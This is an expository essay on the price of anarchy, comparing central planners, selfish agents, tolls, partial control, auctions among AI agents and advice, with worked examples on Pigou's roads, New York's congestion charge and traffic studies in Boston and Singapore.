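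Operators of robot fleets can control their robots directly. ITPro's *Ocado works out how to control 1,000 robots at once* reported that Ocado compared the task to directing Heathrow's aircraft if they all circled within a few kilometres of one another. Ocado now has more than 17,000 robots across its warehouses (Ocado Group, 2026). Its software communicates with them ten times a second and can change a robot's mission mid-journey. Amazon, which has deployed a million robots, likens its DeepFleet model to "an intelligent traffic management system" and says it improves the fleet's travel time by 10%. These robots belong to the company that directs them and have no rival goals, so getting them to comply is mostly an engineering problem. Drivers and the agents of competing firms, however, may have their own reasons not to follow a coordinator's instructions.

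Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* calls its language-model orchestrator a "Coach/Commander" that sees the big picture and directs up to 300 subagents. Moonshot trains only the orchestrator, which it says makes accountability clear and training stable. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends running agents in parallel because together they can search more widely than one agent can. That is a reason to use many agents, but not necessarily to put one in charge. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* gives a more direct reason for coordination. At the software company Cursor, coding agents of equal status got in one another's way until planner agents took over the division of work.

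### What a price-of-anarchy result leaves unproved

Roughgarden begins by observing that selfish outcomes could be improved "given dictatorial control over everyone's actions", but that such control can be costly or infeasible. He looked for conditions under which agents do nearly as well without it. A high price of anarchy is evidence that the selfish outcome is bad, but a measurement of the actual loss is better evidence.

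None of the other premises follows from the ratio. Calculating it requires assuming that the agents are selfish, or at least that each changes only its own choice. Learning how real agents choose requires records of their decisions, or experiments in which an agent can help the group by accepting a worse outcome for itself.

Whether a coordinator can produce a better plan depends on the particular coordinator and on the data and deadlines it will have in use. *SwarmBench* (2026) tests this ability in language models by having a single orchestrator plan the task, create and coordinate subagents, and combine their results. Developers already know of several ways orchestrators fail. Moonshot AI reports that some hand everything to one subagent and others create meaningless subtasks that make them look busy. An orchestrator must also notice when one subagent's finding matters to another and pass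 it on, and Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* warns that critical details are often lost after several such handoffs.

Compliance can be partial, and trials can measure it. If half the drivers whom the planner sends down Pigou's long road take the short one instead, the average trip is 48.75 minutes, which is still three quarters of the possible saving. If only one in ten obeys, the average is about 57 minutes. A trial has to run long enough for drivers to discover that disobeying shortens their own trip.

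The last premise requires a comparison of whole systems, including the coordinator's overhead and its failures. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* describes a single central agent that manages all interactions as impractical for large systems because of delays, limits on scale and poor fault tolerance. Even rare failures can cancel a steady gain. Suppose the planner on Pigou's roads saves 15 minutes on a normal day, but the average trip takes 3 hours whenever the planner breaks down. The planner does more harm than good if it breaks down on more than one day in nine, and a trial on normal days would not show this.

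The comparison should also include milder remedies. Measured against the toll on Braess's link, for example, a planner saves no time at all.

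## The case for leaving decisions with the agents

The price of anarchy compares agents who decide for themselves with an ideal planner. A real coordinator has to gather information about the agents and search for a plan in limited time, and both tasks use up part of the gain from coordination. Agents who decide for themselves may therefore fall well short of the ideal planner and still do about as well as a real one.

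### What a real planner can guarantee

Suppose two robots guard two sites, X and Y, and each site is worth 1 if at least one robot watches it. Robot A can watch either site. Robot B can watch X or stay idle. The best plan sends A to Y and B to X, for a total of 2. If A watches X and B stays idle, the total is only 1, but neither robot can raise it by moving alone. A would still cover only one site if it moved to Y, and B would add nothing by joining A at X. This arrangement is therefore an equilibrium with half the best total, so the price of anarchy is 1/2.

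*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) uses this game to show that the bad equilibrium survives even if the robots care only about the total. But A has no preference between the sites, so a small bonus for watching Y would draw it away and leave X for B. If Y were worth 0.99, however, A would have a reason to stay at X, and the robots would get 1 out of a possible 1.99.

Adrian Vetta proved in 2002 that agents at equilibrium always secure at least half the best achievable value in a class he called valid utility games. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) lists the three conditions and shows that a model of competing AI tools meets them:

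- An agent adds less to the total when more agents are already taking part.
- Each agent receives at least what it adds.
- The agents together receive no more than the total.

The proof also assumes that the total never falls when agents cover more. Let W be the total at an equilibrium and W* the best achievable total. No agent gains by switching alone to its part in the best plan, so each receives at least what it would add by switching. Because contributions diminish, these additions sum to at least W* − W. The agents together receive at most W, so W ≥ W* − W, which means W is at least half of W*. In the game with two robots, A would add 1 at Y and B would add 0 at X, so the additions sum to 1, which equals W* − W = 2 − 1. This is a smoothness argument, so the guarantee also covers agents with low regret.

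The simplest planner is greedy. It assigns the robots one at a time, each to the option that adds most to the total so far. Since both sites add 1, it may send A to X, which leaves nothing useful for B to do. The total is then 1, the same as in the bad equilibrium. Arroues-Paykin, Boursier and Perchet (2026), in *Approximating Optimal Policies in Heterogeneous Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits*, cite a 1978 proof that greedy assignment achieves at least half the best value when contributions diminish in this way. They also cite a more elaborate algorithm that guarantees 1 − 1/e of the best value, or about 63%.

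No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% unless P = NP. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. P = NP would mean that a computer can quickly find a solution to any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe this is false, but Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that the question was still open in late November 2026.

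An operator that owns the agents can also choose what each of them tries to maximise. Suppose it makes two robots at the same site split the site's value, even though the second adds nothing. B now earns 1/2 by joining A at X and nothing by staying idle, so it joins. A's share drops to 1/2, so A moves to Y, where it earns 1, and the robots have reached the best plan by themselves. *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2021) showed that well-chosen rules of this kind guarantee 63% of the best plan's value at every equilibrium, which is as much as the best efficient planner can guarantee. The guarantee rises to 82% if the last agent at a resource always adds at least half as much as the first.

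| Who decides in coverage games of any size | Guaranteed share of the best value |
|---|---|
| Agents paid exactly what they add | 50% |
| A greedy planner | 50% |
| The best efficient planner | 63% |
| Agents with well-designed goals | 63% |

A similar limit applies to congestion games with linear costs, where the bound for a finite number of selfish agents is 2.5 times the optimum. Paccagnan and Gairing (2021), in *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, proved that no efficient planner can guarantee less than twice the optimum, even with full control over every agent, again unless P = NP. Full control therefore improves the guarantee only from 2.5 to 2. One of their algorithms gets arbitrarily close to this limit by simulating selfish agents who pay taxes and learn over many rounds. The limit is lower where congestion matters less. It is 1.1 if the part of the cost that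 grows with use is at most a tenth of a lone user's cost.

All these figures are worst cases. A planner with two robots can check all four combinations and pick the best. Twenty robots with two options each have about a million combinations, which a computer can still check, but a hundred robots have about 10³⁰, which is too many to check. Road traffic is easier to plan because each driver is a negligible part of it. Paccagnan and Gairing note that a planner can then compute the optimum efficiently even for very large networks. Computational limits are therefore a weak argument against a traffic planner, but a stronger one against a scheduler of many large, indivisible jobs.

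Vetta's guarantee can fail when agents cannot see one another's choices. *Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints* (2022) states that the standard definition of a valid utility game puts no limits on what agents can learn about those choices. If ten robots cannot see one another, all of them may go to the most valuable of ten nearly equal sites and secure only about a tenth of the total value.

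### Knowledge that only the agents have

Even unlimited computing power would not give a planner the facts it needs. This was central to Hayek's case against planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). If one mind had all the relevant information, he argued, finding the best plan would be a matter of pure logic. But the information is scattered among many people, and much of it concerns temporary local circumstances, such as an idle machine or a ship about to sail half empty. Statistics leave such details out, because they add up things that differ in place and quality. Hayek concluded that the decision should go to the "man on the spot", who knows the circumstances and can act on them at once.

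Suppose ten robots work in ten separate rooms. Each room has two possible jobs, one worth 1 and the other worthless, and only the robot in the room can see which is which. If the robots choose for themselves, they choose correctly and produce a total of 10. A planner who assigns jobs without asking produces 5 on average. A planner who asks first can also get 10, but this takes ten reports and ten instructions, and some of the jobs may change in the meantime.

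People on the spot also need to know how their choices affect everyone else, and Hayek thought that they learn this from prices. In his example, tin becomes scarce somewhere in the world and its price rises. Users of tin then economise, although hardly any of them know what caused the shortage.

Defenders of planning can reply that computing has become cheap, as Cottrell and Cockshott's estimates showed, and that sensing has too. Sensors and phones now report positions, stocks and idle machines automatically, so a half-empty lorry can appear in a database as soon as it leaves. Ocado's software tracks where all its warehouse robots are heading, information that no single robot needs. For a fleet like this, local knowledge consists mostly of measurements that a coordinator can collect.

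The reply is weaker when the coordinator has to ask for information. A sensor can locate a passenger but cannot measure how much arriving early is worth to them. Firms may still exaggerate when asked about their own agents, no matter how fast communication is.

Hayek's argument also has a gap, because it relies on prices. Drivers on Pigou's roads know both travel times and still choose badly, since no price reflects the delay they cause. Local knowledge is enough in the ten rooms because no robot's choice affects another robot. Where choices do affect others, Hayek's argument gives little support for leaving decisions with the agents unless they face prices that reflect those effects.

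### Large populations

On Pigou's roads, the loss from selfish choices does not shrink as the number of drivers grows, even though one driver among a million has almost no effect on the others. With two drivers, both can end up on the short road for an hour each, while the best plan puts one on each road for an average of 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3, and it is still 4/3 with two million drivers.

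Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games* when having more agents reduces the price of anarchy. If agents share a fixed amount of traffic equally and delays are linear, the worst-case ratio falls from 5/2 towards 4/3 as the number of agents grows. Adding agents removes the extra loss that arises when each one controls a large share of the traffic, but small agents still delay one another. Paccagnan and Gairing caution that getting close to the limit may take a very large number of agents.

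In some auctions the loss can disappear, but a large number of bidders is not enough to ensure this. Feldman and colleagues describe an auction with as many identical units for sale as bidders. Each bidder wants up to two units and values each of them at between 2 and 3. The highest bids win, and the winners pay the highest losing bid for every unit. Suppose all bidders offer full value for the unit they value more and zero for the other. Each then wins one unit and pays nothing, because the highest losing bid is zero. To win a second unit, a bidder would have to outbid somebody else, which would raise the price of both units to at least 2. The bidder would pay at least 4 more for a unit worth at most 3, so nobody tries. The average unit is worth 2.67 to its winner, compared with 2.75 under the best allocation. This 3% loss is the same with a thousand bidders as with a million.

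The loss shrinks towards zero as an auction grows if each bidder has a small, independent chance of not turning up and the supply grows with the number of bidders. Nobody can then predict which bid will set the price, and the chance that one bidder's extra bid changes it approaches zero, so bidders have less and less reason to hold back bids. The guaranteed limit on the loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of bidders, so quadrupling the bidders halves it.

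Adding agents can also make outcomes much worse. Arroues-Paykin and colleagues studied devices that share radio channels, using a bandit model, in which agents repeatedly choose among options with uncertain rewards. Each device is active only part of the time, and its message gets through only if no other device on the same channel is active. Suppose ten devices are each active half the time and one channel is vastly better than the other. All ten choose the better channel, and a message gets through on it only about 1% of the time. A planner who gave that channel to a single device would get a message through 50% of the time, or about 51 times as often. This ratio grows without limit as devices are added, and there is no better equilibrium to steer them to.

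The same model gives a very different result when the channels are equally good and there are enough of them. If no device is active more than 1% of the time and an average of about half a device is active per channel, the bound on the price of anarchy is 1.015. The bound approaches 1 as each device's activity shrinks, as long as the channels do not become overloaded. At six times that load, the bound is about 2.5. If the best channel is twice as good as the worst, the bound doubles.

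Central planning is difficult in this model too. Arroues-Paykin and colleagues proved that finding the best assignment is NP-hard even if the planner knows how active every device is, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. A greedy planner guarantees at least 37% of the best result if it places the devices in an arbitrary order and at least 61% if it places the busiest first.

Valizadeh, Zhang and Mubin (2026), in *Autonomy with structural task allocation games*, found that competition can help when agents choose paths through a network of interdependent tasks. They derived a price-of-anarchy bound of 2 and observed that in some domains the actual ratio approaches 1 as the number of agents increases. The coverage game offers a possible explanation. If a third robot that can watch either site joins while A is at X and B is idle, it goes to Y without being told to, and the total is 2.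 Extra robots can thus replace coordination, much as extra road or link capacity can, but they cost money, and they do harm when they crowd a resource that is already full.

Feldman and colleagues' auction result also depends on the bidders' absences being independent. Suppose a thousand agents choose between two identical links by coin toss. The busier link gets about 513 agents on average if each tosses its own coin, but all 1,000 if they all act on the same toss. Agents built on the same AI model may choose alike in this way, and a large population of them would then behave like one large agent.

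### What coordination costs

Agents may be right not to spend resources on planning together, even when they know a better joint plan exists. Probine, Low and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?*, examine when joint planning is worth those resources. In their smallest example, two robots stand at the same point on a line. The team incurs one penalty for the robots' movement and another for their closeness. The closeness penalty is 1 when the robots are together and shrinks as the gap widens.

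If one robot moves a small distance d, the movement adds 0.5d² to the total cost and the penalty falls by only about 0.44d², so neither robot moves alone. If both move by d in opposite directions, the movement adds d², but the gap is twice as wide and the penalty falls by about 1.78d². The best joint move lowers the total cost from 1 to 0.886. Planning together therefore saves this team at most 0.114, and if the messages add more than that to the total cost, the robots should stay where they are.

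The team can also plan jointly for only part of a task. In a version with six time steps, robots that do not coordinate may swap sides unnecessarily. Joint planning in steps 4 and 5 is enough to prevent this, so the best policy favours short periods of coordination that include those steps. With ten steps there are more ways to go wrong, and the best policy favours a longer period, from step 3 to step 8.

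These robots share a goal and know exactly what it is. Rival agents would also have to agree on a plan and on how to divide the burden of communicating. Probine and colleagues' algorithm determines when to coordinate by computing many of the ways the task could turn out, which itself takes substantial planning.

Coordination can also be limited to small groups. *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (2023) studies teams in which up to k agents at a time can change their choices together. In the coverage game, coordination between pairs is enough to remove the bad equilibrium, because A can move to Y while B moves to X.

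Sometimes central coordination is barely an option. Chandan and colleagues cite Blackjack, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, to put groups of largely autonomous satellites into low orbit. The satellites must make decisions among themselves because their links to ground control are slow and unreliable. Guo et al. (2019), in *The Price of Anarchy*, designed a resource allocation method that keeps working when many messages are lost. It lets operators choose how far to decentralise based on how much communication they expect to lose.

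Agents that coordinate without a centre also have to communicate. If each of 100 agents exchanges messages with all the others, 4,950 pairs need a connection, whereas a central coordinator needs only 100 connections. The burden of communication is a good reason to let agents act independently when their choices barely affect one another, but it can be a reason to use a central coordinator when they have to coordinate closely.

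## The case for prices, rules and advice instead of control

Agents whose choices affect one another can coordinate without exchanging plans if each faces a price that reflects its effect on the others. This idea underlies a third position, between central control and leaving agents alone. The agents still choose for themselves, but someone changes the prices they face, the goals they pursue or the information they have.

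### The marginal-cost toll

A marginal-cost toll charges each user for the extra delay they cause others. When a share x of the drivers is on Pigou's short road, one more driver adds a total of x hours to the others' trips, so the toll should be worth x hours of a driver's time. Under the best plan x is 1/2, so the toll is worth 30 minutes. With this toll, taking the short road is equivalent to a trip of x + 1/2 hours, while the long road takes 1 hour. Drivers join the short road until the two are equal, at x = 1/2, and the average trip takes 45 minutes, the same as under the best plan. The toll needs to be higher when delay rises more steeply with traffic. If the short road takes x⁴ hours, for example, the right toll is worth 48 minutes for a 12-minute drive.

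The method works on any road network. A road's total travel time is its traffic multiplied by its delay, and the delay plus the toll is the rate at which this total grows as traffic increases. At the optimum, moving a driver to another route cannot lower the total, so no route has a lower delay plus toll than the ones in use, and no driver has a reason to switch. Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer (2010), in *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks*, credit Beckmann and others with this result, which assumes that all drivers value time equally.

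Tolls can also produce the best average time when drivers value time differently, at least if they all share a starting point and a destination. Suppose half of Pigou's drivers would pay $30 to save an hour and the other half would pay $10. When the drivers split evenly between the two roads, the short road saves half an hour, which is worth $15 to the first group and $5 to the second. Any toll between $5 and $15 therefore produces the best average time. But the second group, which may well be the poorer one, takes the long road every day.

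The toll alone does not make Pigou's drivers better off. Those on the short road spend 30 minutes driving and pay the equivalent of another 30, and the rest drive for an hour as before. The whole gain is the toll revenue, which averages the equivalent of 15 minutes per driver. If the toll collector returns it in equal shares, everyone ends up with the equivalent of a 45-minute drive.

### New York's congestion charge

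In January 2025 New York City began charging cars $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street during the day. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) used Google Maps trips, with other large US cities as a comparison, to estimate that the charge raised average speeds in the zone by 11%. The gain was 15% in the first four months and 10% afterwards, which is consistent with some drivers returning as they learned that the roads were faster.

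Roads outside the zone also sped up. Speeds rose by 6.4% on roads where at least 80% of the drivers also used the zone's streets. Drivers whose trips were entirely outside the zone paid nothing and travelled 0.4% to 1.9% faster. There are so many of these trips that their small gains make up most of the benefit to drivers. An earlier version of the paper, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook et al., 2025), puts drivers' total gain at $14.3 million a week or more, before counting any use of the revenue. *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds* (Warren, 2026) reports that the city's health department found no increase in pollution near the major highways outside the zone, although opponents had expected diverted traffic to pollute other neighbourhoods.

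Simpler measures give a more mixed picture. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), whose affiliate collects the toll, compared traffic in 2025 with traffic before the charge. Its *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) gives 11% fewer vehicle entries, 7.1% fewer miles driven and speeds 4.6% higher than a year earlier. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) shows that weekday entries fell by another 3.4% in 2026, but the city's indicator of taxi speeds also dropped to 6.5 miles per hour, the lowest in its open records. These figures could still be consistent with the 11% estimate, because traffic might have been even slower without the charge. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) estimates a 40% fall in traffic volumes but says the true figure may be closer to 20%. Its comparison is within Manhattan, so the estimate would be too high if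 drivers moved from tolled to untolled streets.

New York's charge is far from a marginal-cost toll. A car pays $9 whether it drives one block or circles all day, and whether it drives at six in the morning or in the afternoon, when traffic is worst. Taxi passengers pay only $0.75 a trip and ride-hailing passengers $1.50. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that these lower rates are unfair and make the charge less effective, since private cars are a minority of the traffic in the zone. SparkyData's counts are consistent with their argument. In 2026, weekday entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7%, while those by taxis and ride-hailing cars rose by 2%.

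*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* argues that road pricing succeeds mainly by reducing demand, and that its effect on the price of anarchy is hard to establish. New York's congestion charge fits this description, because fewer vehicles entered the zone and speeds rose almost everywhere, whereas rerouting alone would have slowed some roads down. The charge is good evidence that people respond to a price, even a crude one. But we can't tell from the higher speeds whether drivers now divide themselves better among the roads, or how close the city's traffic has come to the optimum.

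### Controlling part of the traffic

A coordinator can also assign routes to some of the traffic and let the rest respond selfishly. This is Stackelberg routing, named after an economic model in which a leader moves first and the others adapt. On Pigou's roads, a coordinator that controls 10% of the traffic should send all of it down the long road. The other 90% take the short road for 0.9 hours each, so the average trip takes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 hours, which is 36% of the possible saving. Controlling half of the traffic is enough to achieve the full saving, with an average trip of 0.75 hours.

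The drivers under control gain nothing, because their trip still takes an hour. Those who choose for themselves take 54 minutes in the first case and 30 in the second. A vehicle owner would hand over control only if they were paid or cared about the total travel time of all drivers.

For networks of parallel roads, Roughgarden's method computes the best plan for all the traffic and then assigns the controlled vehicles to its slowest routes first, since selfish drivers would avoid those. He proved that if the coordinator controls a share α of the traffic, the total delay is at most 4/(3 + α) times the optimum when delays are linear and at most 1/α times the optimum for any delays.

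| Share under control | Limit with linear delays | Limit with any delays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.33 | none |
| 10% | 1.29 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.14 | 2 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Neither limit can be lowered. Suppose Pigou's short road takes 2x hours instead of x. Selfish drivers then split evenly between the two roads, and every trip takes an hour. A coordinator that controls half the traffic can send it down the long road, but this only replaces the drivers who would have gone there anyway, so the average stays at 60 minutes. The optimum is 52.5 minutes, which makes the ratio 1.14. The coordinator would have to control three quarters of the traffic to reach the optimum.

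The guarantee for arbitrary delays doesn't extend to every network. Bonifaci and colleagues constructed networks in which the ratio grows with the size of the network whatever the coordinator does, even if it controls 99% of the traffic. The remaining selfish drivers can slow down roads that other traffic depends on. In networks of M/M/1 queues, extra capacity can make up for the lack of full control. A coordinator that controls a share α of the traffic can match the optimum on the original links if each link has 1 + √(1 − α) times its original capacity. That is twice the capacity with no control, and 1.5 times if the coordinator controls three quarters of the traffic.

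### Auctions for prompts

Tolls suit roads because delay is easy to measure. It is harder to know which of a hundred AI models will give the best answer to a question at a reasonable cost. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) analyses markets in which AI agents bid for each user prompt. The highest bidder pays its bid, answers the prompt and collects a reward that depends on the quality of the answer. An agent values a prompt at the reward it expects minus the cost of answering.

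An agent that bids its full value makes no profit, so agents bid less, which economists call bid shading. If all agents shade by the same percentage, the agent with the highest value still wins. If they shade by different percentages, it can lose. Suppose A values a prompt at 90 cents and B values it at 80. If A expects weak competition and bids 60 cents while B bids 65, B wins, and the market loses 10 cents of value.

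An equilibrium achieves at least half the best possible value. Let v be the prompt's value to the agent that values it most, and p the winning bid. If that agent had bid v/2, it would either have won and made a profit of v/2, or lost and made nothing. It could lose only if p was at least v/2, so in both cases its profit would have been at least v/2 − p. Its profit at equilibrium is no lower, and the platform receives p, so the total value is at least v/2. Drawing the alternative bid at random from a suitable range raises the guarantee to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

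The guarantee rises to 86.5% if the agents' values are independent of one another. In practice they aren't, because a hard prompt is hard for every model, but Trivedi and colleagues proved that nearly the same guarantee holds if the values are almost independent once the prompt is known.

Close competition also raises the guarantee. If a rival always values the prompt at at least half the expected top value, competition secures that half and the 63% guarantee applies to the other half, for a total of 82%. A rival that is close on most prompts but not all helps much less, unless there are several. If two models reach 90% of the expected top value on nine prompts out of ten, the guarantee stays at about 63%. With four such models it is 74%, and with sixteen it is 84%.

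Trivedi and colleagues then simulated auctions on EmbedLLM, a dataset of scored answers from 112 language models to more than 30,000 prompts. With 110 models bidding, a typical equilibrium achieved 99.2% of the best possible value. An equilibrium chosen to be as harmful as possible, in which each bidder stayed within 5% of its best profit, still achieved 98.8%. Sending every prompt to the single best model achieved 78.1%, and a central router that sorted prompts into 20 types and used the best model for each achieved 89.4%.

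The comparison with the router is biased toward the auction, because the bidders could estimate their value for each prompt while the router knew only the prompt's type. Those estimates came from the models' records on similar prompts, and a router with the same records could have matched the best allocation. The auction has an advantage only where agents know things about themselves that a platform cannot find out. The bidders were also simulated strategies, so the result does not show how language models would bid for themselves.

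The largest loss among four hand-picked markets was 5.1%, when one strong general model competed with three weak specialists. Replacing one specialist with a second strong model cut the loss to 0.8%. A platform can create such competition by entering its own model, although it may then be tempted to favour that model.

### Designing what agents want

An operator that owns its agents can build the toll into their goals instead of charging money. Suppose every vehicle on Pigou's roads counts its own delay plus half of the delay it causes others. When a fraction x of the vehicles takes the short road, each counts that trip as x + x/2 hours. Two thirds of the vehicles therefore take the short road, and the average trip takes 46.7 minutes. Counting only half of the delay to others thus achieves 89% of the possible time saving.

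Bonifaci and colleagues cite a result by Chen and Kempe that if all agents give the same weight β to the delay they cause others, the price of anarchy is at most 1/β on any network, under a mild condition on the delays. But if even a small fixed share of the traffic is entirely selfish, no such limit exists, however altruistic the rest are. A company therefore cannot guarantee a good outcome on roads it shares with others by giving its own vehicles considerate goals.

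Agents can also learn how much weight to give one another's losses. In *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022), each agent chooses how to divide its own loss among the members of the group, then tries to reduce the mixture of losses it ends up with. The agent keeps its division while its mixed loss is falling and changes it otherwise. Suppose two vehicles are both on Pigou's short road and need an hour each. A selfish vehicle gains nothing by moving to the long road, which also takes an hour. If the two share their losses equally, moving cuts each one's loss from 60 minutes to 45, because the vehicle still on the short road needs only 30.

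Gemp and colleagues chose this approach because a central coordinator would have to collect every agent's preferences again whenever they changed, and its failure would stop the whole system. Their method, D3C, improved the results for each agent and for the group in several games, including a version of Braess's network. They acknowledge that, under the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, no mechanism can always reach the best total, balance its budget, get every agent to join voluntarily and leave none with a reason to deviate, so D3C only aims to come close.

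Reward rules can guarantee less when agents cannot all see one another. In the game with two robots and two sites, splitting a shared site's value led robot A to leave site X to B and move to Y. If A cannot see B, both sites look equally good to A whatever the reward rule, so A may stay at X, making the total 1 instead of 2. Singh and Brown (2026) proved that this loss is general in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*. In coverage games, the best guarantee falls from 63% to 50% or less if even one agent cannot see one other agent. If three agents out of ten see nobody else, it is at most 25%.

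The paper's other results are more encouraging for a designer. A guarantee of 50% remains possible if at least one agent in every pair can see the other. In some tasks, each additional agent adds at least as much as the one before, as when several robots have to lift something together. One of the best rules for these tasks rewards each agent as if it were alone, so a lost connection makes no difference. The designer needs to know how a site's value depends on the number of agents there and who can see whom, but not which sites will exist or what each agent will be able to do.

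### Steering by advice

Advice is the mildest intervention, but on road networks like Pigou's it cannot improve on the usual equilibrium if drivers are selfish and well informed. In practice, drivers don't always insist on the fastest route, and Google's rerouting trial in ten US cities relied on that.

*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* tests advice on simulated agents in Braess's network. The agents are Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of how well each route has worked in each situation they observe. The recommender controls only which situation each agent is told it is in. By choosing one for which the agent's current estimates favour the desired route, it can steer even a large group to the social optimum. The method exploits the agents' imperfect learning, and the researchers expect it to fail on agents whose regret shrinks to zero. They call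 the task the "Learning Dynamic Manipulation Problem", and manipulation is a fair word because the recommender decides what the agents will choose, even though the choice is formally theirs.

Honest information can help when drivers do not know the state of the roads. Suppose Pigou's long road takes 30 minutes on half the days and 90 on the others. Uninformed drivers expect it to take an hour, so they all take the short road and need an hour every day. Informed drivers split evenly between the roads on the good days and need 30 minutes. On the bad days they all take the short road and still need an hour, so their average is 45 minutes.

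But more information can do harm, because drivers who all hear that one road is slow may crowd onto the other. *On Network Congestion Reduction Using Public Signals Under Boundedly Rational User Equilibria* (Massicot and Langbort, 2024) gives an example with two roads in which announcing the conditions every day raises the average trip from 110 minutes to 111. In that example, it is best to announce nothing if drivers always take a route within 1.7 minutes of the quickest, but to announce everything if they accept one up to 5.5 minutes slower. An adviser therefore needs to know how carefully drivers choose their routes as well as the state of the roads.

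### The centre that remains

All of these methods still need a centre to set the tolls, run the auction, design the goals or give the advice, but they change what it has to know and what it can decide.

| Method | What the centre must know | What the agents still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning every action | Each agent's options and costs, and current conditions | Nothing |
| Stackelberg routing | The best plan for all the traffic, and how the rest will respond | The routes of the uncontrolled traffic |
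| Tolls | How much delay each road's users cause one another | Whether to travel, and by which route |
| Auctions | The bids, and how good the winner's answer is | Which prompts to bid for, and how much |
| Designed goals | How value depends on the number of agents, and who can see whom | Which action best serves the goal |
| Advice | Current conditions, and how agents react to advice | Whether to follow it |

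The difference in knowledge can decide which method works better. When roadworks doubled the time on Pigou's long road without the planner's knowledge, assigning half the drivers to it raised the average trip to 75 minutes. A 30-minute toll set before the roadworks does no harm. With the toll counted as travel time, the short road takes at most 90 minutes and the long one takes 120, so everyone takes the short road and drives for 60 minutes, which is now the best possible result. A fixed toll can still fail. If the long road took only 30 minutes, the same toll would empty the short road and waste the whole gain. A toll that follows the short road's current traffic would be right in both cases, and the toll collector could set it without any information about the long road.

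Moderate mistakes in a toll also do little harm. On Pigou's roads, a toll of 15 or 45 minutes instead of 30 makes the average trip 48.75 minutes, which still achieves three quarters of the possible saving. Even a toll so high that everybody takes the long road leaves the average trip at 60 minutes, the same as with no toll.

Even without direct control, the centre keeps considerable power. New York's authorities set the congestion charge at $9 for a private car and $0.75 for a taxi passenger, and it raised more than $550 million in its first year, according to the MTA. An authority that depends on such revenue may want the toll that raises the most money, even if another toll would reduce delay more. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so bidders don't have to trust the platform about the price, but they still have to trust whoever grades the answers and decides which models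 may bid.

A driver who thinks a toll is wrong can pay it and take the road anyway. Under central assignment, the coordinator makes that choice. This freedom is worth keeping where the worst result of a bad choice is a longer trip, but not where it is a collision between two robots.

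## How much selfish routing costs on real roads

Whether traffic needs a toll or a coordinator depends on how much time selfish routing wastes. Researchers can time the trips that drivers make now, but nobody has ever sent a whole city's drivers along the optimal routes, so the optimal travel time has to be calculated, and the result depends heavily on the method. For Boston and its surroundings, three studies put the ratio of travel time under selfish routing to optimal travel time at about 1.05, up to 1.30 and about 1.5.

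### Estimates from traffic models

Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, modelled Boston's principal roads as 246 one-way segments between 88 intersections. They sent all the traffic from Harvard Square to Boston Common and calculated the equilibrium and the optimum for different numbers of cars. The price of anarchy peaked at about 1.30, at 10,000 cars an hour. The same method gave peaks of 1.28 for a trip in New York and 1.24 for one in London.

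These figures are high partly because each is the worst ratio across all traffic volumes, and partly because the delay curve is very steep, a polynomial of degree 10. A road filled to capacity takes 20% longer to drive than an empty one, and a road 20% over capacity takes more than twice as long. Even so, the Boston peak is far below 3.51, the worst case for delays of that degree.

Youn and colleagues also looked for Braess's paradox by closing one road segment at a time. Six of the 246 closures in Boston shortened the average trip, as did seven closures in London and twelve in New York. The list would change with a different start or destination, so a city cannot use it to decide which streets to close, but the results suggest that the paradox can occur outside textbook networks.

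The estimate of 1.5 comes from Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2018), in a second paper called *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*. They started with the measured average speed in every minute of 2012 on more than 13,000 road segments in Eastern Massachusetts. They converted the speeds into traffic flows and assumed that these flows were an equilibrium. They then inferred the delay curve and the numbers of trips that would best explain the drivers' choices, and used both to calculate the optimum. For the evening peaks of April 2012, the ratio averaged about 1.5 on each of three highway networks of different sizes.

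The daily values are less reassuring. On the middle network they range from nearly 1 to more than 2.2, with no clear relation to the same days' values on the larger network that contains it. Zhang and colleagues point out that the larger network offers many more routes. But no network with degree-4 delays can have a ratio above 2.2. Either delays in Massachusetts rise more steeply than planners usually assume, or the estimates are too high on some days. They could be too high because the method compares the observed flows with an optimum for the estimated number of trips. If that number is too low, the optimal total travel time is underestimated and the ratio comes out too high.

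### Estimates from recorded trips

In *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) followed individual travellers instead. Tens of thousands of Singapore students carried sensors that recorded their position every 13 seconds. After cleaning the data, the researchers had 32,588 morning trips to school. They divided the recorded times by the best times Google's route planner gave for the same journeys.

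For students who travelled by car, the result depends on when the researchers asked Google for the best route. That route took 19.5 minutes on average in Tuesday morning traffic and 14.1 minutes early on a Sunday. The recorded trips took 1.40 times as long as the Tuesday time and 1.94 times as long as the Sunday time, which implies an average of about 27 minutes. The ratio was about 1 for students who took public transport and between 1.11 and 1.22 for all students together.

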